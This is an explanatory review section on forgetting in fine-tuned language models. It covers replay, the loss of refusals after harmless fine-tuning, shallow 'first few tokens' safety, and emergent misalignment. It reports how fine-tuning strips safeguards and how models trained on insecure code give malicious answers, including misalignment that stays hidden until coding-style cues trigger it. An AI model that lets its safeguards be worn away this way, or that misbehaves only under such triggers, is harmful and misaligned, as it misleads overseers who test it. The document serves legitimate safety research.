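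Generating suitable text from a chat model is harder, because it has learned to respond to users. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text, and it generated material resembling its pretraining data, such as a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying this text protected the model's general knowledge while it learned Verilog. Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty. With the ordinary next-token loss, however, that outside text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn unfamiliar text as well as Verilog. Replay doesn't remove the capacity limit.

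### Which kind of loss these methods prevent

If a model's score on an old task doesn't fall, the method has prevented both erasure and loss of access for whatever the task measures. It is harder to tell whether SFT would have caused erasure or loss of access. None of these studies ran a recovery test on the damaged SFT models, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the forgetting that RL prevents is probably a loss of access to knowledge rather than a loss of the knowledge itself. After SFT on number puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 in open-ended conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, while after RL it was 42.0%. The SFT model is more likely to have answered in the wrong form than to have lost everything it knew. Joshi and colleagues found larger losses on written answers, which also suggests a loss of access.

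SFT also changed the models' hidden states. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared how the hidden states for random Wikipedia paragraphs related to one another before and after training on a new task. On a scale where 1 means no change, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. The measure subtracts the average hidden state first, so a shift shared by all the paragraphs should have little effect on it. SFT must have changed how the hidden states differ from one another. That could include erasing information, but the network may still contain the same information in a different arrangement.

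Self-generated replay has the clearest result, because the small model kept every earlier task at full accuracy. But those tasks follow simple rules that a sample of generated text can cover well, whereas such a sample will contain few of the obscure facts that a large model knows. Replaying text without those facts may still keep them accessible by preventing a shift that affects them all, but it would probably do less against the slow, fact-specific erosion that Palit and colleagues observed. In their small network, replay reduced this erosion less than it reduced the collapse.

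## How losing safety behaviour differs from losing skills

The old behaviours that Joshi and colleagues saw decline after fine-tuning included refusals, programming and written mathematics. Safety behaviour such as refusing differs from a skill because it is a choice among things the model can already do. Almost any language model can write "I can't help with that", and a model that declines to explain embezzlement could usually explain it. A model may therefore stop refusing without losing any of its skills.

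### What a refusal requires

The case for treating the two losses differently is an argument in four steps:

1. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm, be able to write a refusal, and favour refusing over complying.
2. Fine-tuning can change what the model favours and leave the other two intact.
3. After harmless fine-tuning, models that have stopped refusing can still recognize harm and write refusals.
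4. So they have lost a preference, not knowledge or a skill.

The second step is easy to illustrate. Suppose a model can open its answer in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance, and the refusal's logit is higher by m. The probability of refusing is then

1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

which is 95% when m is 3 and 5% when m is −3. A single shift of 6, the same for every harmful request, would turn a safe model into an unsafe one. Erasing the birth cities of 100,000 invented people would mean destroying 100,000 separate items.

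The first step is only roughly true, because some safety behaviour depends on skill. For example, a model needs some knowledge of chemistry to detect that a chemistry question could help someone make a weapon. The third step has to be tested with experiments.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it doesn't show whether the preference for refusing survives. That preference is also stored in the weights. Fine-tuning may have outweighed it, leaving the safety behaviour hidden, or overwritten it, erasing the preference even though every skill is intact.

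### Losses after harmless fine-tuning

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that chat models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca instructions. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, credit them with the first demonstration of this kind.

Kalajdzievski ran a small test on the Llama 2 chat model from the scaling-law experiments, using the rank-8 adapters, which had caused the least forgetting. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions. After training on news articles it refused 24, and after training on the OpenOrca instructions it refused 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused anything that the original had accepted, so training on news removed a quarter of the original refusals and training on OpenOrca removed half.

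The skills followed the opposite pattern. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge's school science questions fell substantially after training on news and only slightly after training on OpenOrca. Kalajdzievski argues that OpenOrca's worked reasoning keeps that skill in use, but that the dataset also trains the model to do what users ask. If so, the loss of skills and the loss of safety behaviour depend on different features of the data.

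The numbers are small, however. All eight changes after news training went the same way, which would be unlikely by chance, but the contrast between the two datasets also depends on only eight prompts. The starting safety score is also odd, because Zheng and colleagues gave the same chat model 100% on prompts from the same collection. The two studies must have differed in their prompts, settings or scoring.

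Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, made a larger comparison using newer models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca and measured how often the models gave harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions. The table gives percentages, averaged over two runs.

| Model and method | Harmful answers, before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU, before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
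|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Guo and colleagues describe the damage to skills as comparatively mild, which is fair for the short runs. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama lost about three-quarters of its safe answers and about a third of its margin above guessing on MMLU. But with 5,000 examples it lost over 90% of that margin, while harmful answers became slightly less common.

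The longer LoRA run on Llama is the best evidence that a model can lose safety behaviour while keeping most of its skills. Harmful answers rose from 6% to 45%, while the MMLU score fell by only 3.3 points and the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 2.5.

The researchers also tested whether safety behaviour might be fragile simply because models learn it late in their development. They trained models on two ordinary tasks and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 90.9 to 77.4, but it had scored 92.6 before any SciQ training, so this was not a newly learned skill. The fairest comparison is Qwen's knowledge of a set of news articles. Training raised that score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the Alpaca examples lowered it to 37.9, undoing about a fifth of the gain. Refusals were much more fragile than this knowledge, though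 one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

Extra safety training gave little protection against full fine-tuning. After training on about 10,000 refusals, Llama gave no harmful answers on the benchmark, but fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 60%.

Other harmless datasets do much less damage. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), training Llama 2 chat to summarize dialogues raised harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but training it on school mathematics raised them only to 3.3%. A Gemma model stayed below 3% after each of three harmless tasks. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same mathematics data substantially reduced safety in a smaller Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The model and the training settings evidently matter as well as the data. Guo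 and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the damage to aggressive settings. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion weights, so it is an open question whether the largest models are as fragile.

### Safety in the first few words

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its opening) × P(the rest, given the opening).

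Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.9 before safety training. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, their product falls from 0.45 to 0.0009 and the model looks safe. Anything that later raises the first factor brings the harmful answers back, because the second is still 0.9.

Llama 2 chat began its responses to 96% of the harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also compared safety-trained models with their versions from before safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

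They also tested the explanation by adding a penalty during harmless fine-tuning. It discouraged changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens much more strongly than changes to later ones. After fine-tuning on the dialogue task, Llama 2 chat gave 3.2% harmful answers with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and its summaries were nearly as good. Much of the loss of safety must therefore have come from changes to the predictions for those first tokens. However, the penalty lowered the same model's score on school mathematics by about four points.

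Safety training can go deeper than this. Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. This changed its predictions at later tokens too, and the model lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

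### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, offer a more general account, in which fine-tuning often adds a thin "wrapper" to an existing ability and leaves the ability itself alone. They taught a small transformer to count how often the letter a appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's, as before, and adding one:

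answer = f(string) + 1,

where f is the old ability and "+ 1" is the wrapper. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to bring back the count of a's. The researchers chose those neurons by their effect on the old task, but deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a network to count.

Fine-tuning sometimes altered the old ability itself. With a higher learning rate and no such shortcut in the data, the model's attention patterns changed too. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training is also a wrapper, which unrelated fine-tuning can remove by accident. They are arguing by analogy, because their small models had no safety training.

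Guo and colleagues looked for the fragile part of real models. For each block of weights, they measured sharpness, or how strongly a small change in the weights affects the probability of a refusal. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, the sharpness of one matrix in the last layer rose 11-fold, while the same measure for science answers rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route near the output that leads from recognizing harm to refusing.

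The rise in sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The researchers calculated sharpness from the gradients of the refusals' log-probability. Those gradients are close to zero when a model is nearly certain to refuse, and they grow as it becomes less certain, whatever the reason. Measuring sharpness at several points during fine-tuning would show whether it rises before the refusals disappear.

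### Whether models still recognize harm

The third step of the argument requires that a model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after it has stopped refusing. Guo and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. On harmful prompts, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers after fine-tuning, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher, so the model complied. The refusal signal seems to be present but outweighed, though a comparison with harmless prompts would show how much of it is a response to harm.

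A second test copied hidden states from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's state at the start of the answer restored 97% of the original preference for refusing, but this doesn't show where the damage was, because the model calculates the score of every possible next word directly from that state. Copying states from earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens late in the network.

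Audio models provide clearer evidence. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned three models that answer spoken questions, each with a frozen encoder that turns sound into hidden states. After training on randomly chosen harmless recordings, the models gave harmful answers on one benchmark at rates of 3% to 33%, compared with less than 8% before training. Adding a written safety instruction to the prompt reduced the rate to nearly zero. Such an instruction can tell a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has to recognise which requests are harmful, so it must have kept that ability.

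Roh and colleagues think text models are different, because fine-tuning them overwrites both harm detection and refusal. Guo and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for short runs. Giving damaged text models the same written instruction would be a simple way to settle this.

An undamaged model can also recognise harm without refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a model continues a harmful answer, the harm becomes easier to detect in its hidden states, yet the model keeps writing. This signal is strongest at the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and weak in the text of the answer itself.

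### Hidden safety or quick relearning

Zheng and colleagues restored a chat model's safety score from 0% to about 99% with only ten training examples. Guo and colleagues also needed ten examples after the short Alpaca runs and 50 after the long ones. They infer that the safety behaviour was still in the weights.

But these examples were refusals of harmful requests, and any capable model that recognizes harm might learn the single rule "refuse requests like these" from ten of them. The experiment lacked a control model that had never received safety training.

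That control matters because making a model begin its answers with a refusal can reduce harmful answers even if the model has had no safety training. When Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 without safety training, harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording of the refusal. A model can learn in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Guo and colleagues later made their damaged models begin each answer with a fixed apology, and harmful answers fell from 86% to 35% in one model and from 60% to 2% in another. They took this as a sign that the safety training had survived, because the apology teaches the model nothing about safety, but the drop may not have depended on that training.

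Some of what Guo and colleagues' second model learned from refusal training probably survived the harmless fine-tuning. The difference between their two models is better evidence for this. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the first model was trained on 256 extra refusals and the second on about 10,000. The same apology removed about 60% of the harmful answers in the first and 96% in the second. If the apology worked only through behaviour learned in pretraining, the extra refusal training should have made little difference.

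Models most likely keep the ability to recognize harm and part of the preference for refusing, and quickly relearn the rest. How much of the preference survives hardly affects the effort of a repair, since ten examples take little effort either way. It may affect how broadly the repair works, because a rule learned from ten examples could be narrower than the original training. A good test would retrain a damaged model and one that never had safety training on refusals about fraud alone, then check both on requests about other kinds of harm and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Guo and colleagues found that most benchmark scores held up after the repair, but benchmarks with fixed answer options would hardly show whether a model had begun to refuse too much.

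### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on subjects that its training data never touched. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment (in the sense of safety, not task alignment). The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

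*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts an increase in misaligned behaviour only if fine-tuning caused it, both the prompts and the misaligned content fall outside the training subject, and it does not come from a loss of capability. A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice therefore does not count. The paper's benchmark scores eight behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items, and tracks refusals, coherence and capability separately.

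A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and found that its answers to openly harmful requests hardly changed.

### Whether emergent misalignment is forgetting

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier alignment, which would make emergent misalignment a kind of forgetting. Two results show that forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

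Domingues and colleagues paired 12 of their 13 harmful datasets with a control that had the same prompts but good answers. The control models were fine-tuned by the same amount, yet showed almost no emergent misalignment. If forgetting through fine-tuning were enough to cause emergent misalignment, the controls should have shown it too.

Second, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Training on incorrect advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so forgotten safety training can't explain its misalignment. However, this version had learned to be a helpful assistant, so it had some good behaviour to lose.

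Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already knew from pretraining. They split the model's hidden states into many directions and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning. One of them, which they call a "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's hidden states produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' hidden states suppressed such answers.

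A single correction was enough, as with the common shift that Palit and colleagues subtracted, so the misaligned models must have kept the ability to give good answers.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, think a misaligned model loses its old character more than it gains a new one. When they asked each misaligned model "Who are you?" 100 times, most gave many different answers, often without naming their real developer. In nearly every case, the models' ability to recognise their own writing also fell to about chance. However, GPT-4.1 still described itself correctly after training on insecure code, unless they asked it to answer as code.

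Broad misalignment may be easier to learn than narrow misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a finding that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but only with an added KL penalty. The broadly misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient.

Emergent misalignment counts as forgetting under the broad definition used for measured forgetting, because the model used to answer these questions well and now doesn't. If the subtraction experiment is a guide, it involves little erasure. But "loss of access" describes only part of the change, since the training has also strengthened conduct that the model rarely showed before.

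### How completely training reverses it

Wang and colleagues found that a little good data seemed to undo the damage. They trained a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code for another 35 steps, with four examples in each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. Tagade and colleagues tried four kinds of harmless data on a misaligned GPT-4.1, including general knowledge questions and practice in recognizing its own writing. An average of four misalignment measures fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model.

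General knowledge questions do not explicitly teach good conduct, so this is stronger evidence of hidden good behaviour than ten refusals are. The correct answers may still have implicitly taught the model that the assistant answers correctly.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned models became almost fully aligned again while training on the same examples that had misaligned them, because they learned to match an aligned model's probabilities for that text. Since the aligned behaviour came from the aligned model, the result is weak evidence of what the misaligned models had kept of their earlier alignment.

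Several results suggest that the misbehaviour also persists after these repairs. Wang and colleagues' model wrote insecure code more often after training on the health advice than after training on the secure code, and some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misalignment.

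*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same on a larger scale. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Models that passed the standard tests still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar result. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary prompts but to 25% of prompts with a coding format. GPT-4.1 trained on the original study's teaching dataset, which had seemed harmless, also gave misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from that dataset.

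The speed of some reversals may also be an artefact of answer length. In Rao and colleagues' first runs, 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The model may partly have learned to associate aligned behaviour with long answers.

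### Suppressed behaviour can return

If harmless training can hide safety behaviour without erasing it, safety training may do the same to harmful behaviour. Conditional misalignment is one example. Shallow safety training is another, because it barely changes the model's predictions for the later parts of a harmful answer.

Jain and colleagues tested this with a harmless behaviour. They trained small models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. A simple classifier could still detect twists from the models' hidden states. The researchers then retrained the models to write twists, along with a control model that had never seen any in pretraining. The refusal experiments lack such a control.

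The control wrote twists in 12% of its stories before retraining, 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300. Two of the fine-tuned models also started at 12%, but reached 56% and 44% after 30 steps, and 69% and 81% after 300. The other four still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before retraining, so their advantage over the control is weaker evidence.

Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that could once write twists, and the control's loss never reached the same level.

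Long enough training might erase knowledge that was at first only suppressed, since Luo, Lee and colleagues found that representations persist after a model stops using them but eventually decay. Developers can't rely on this, because training that uses the model's other skills may preserve the same knowledge. For example, a model has to understand fraud to help a bank detect it, so training on that task would preserve much of what it needs to commit fraud.
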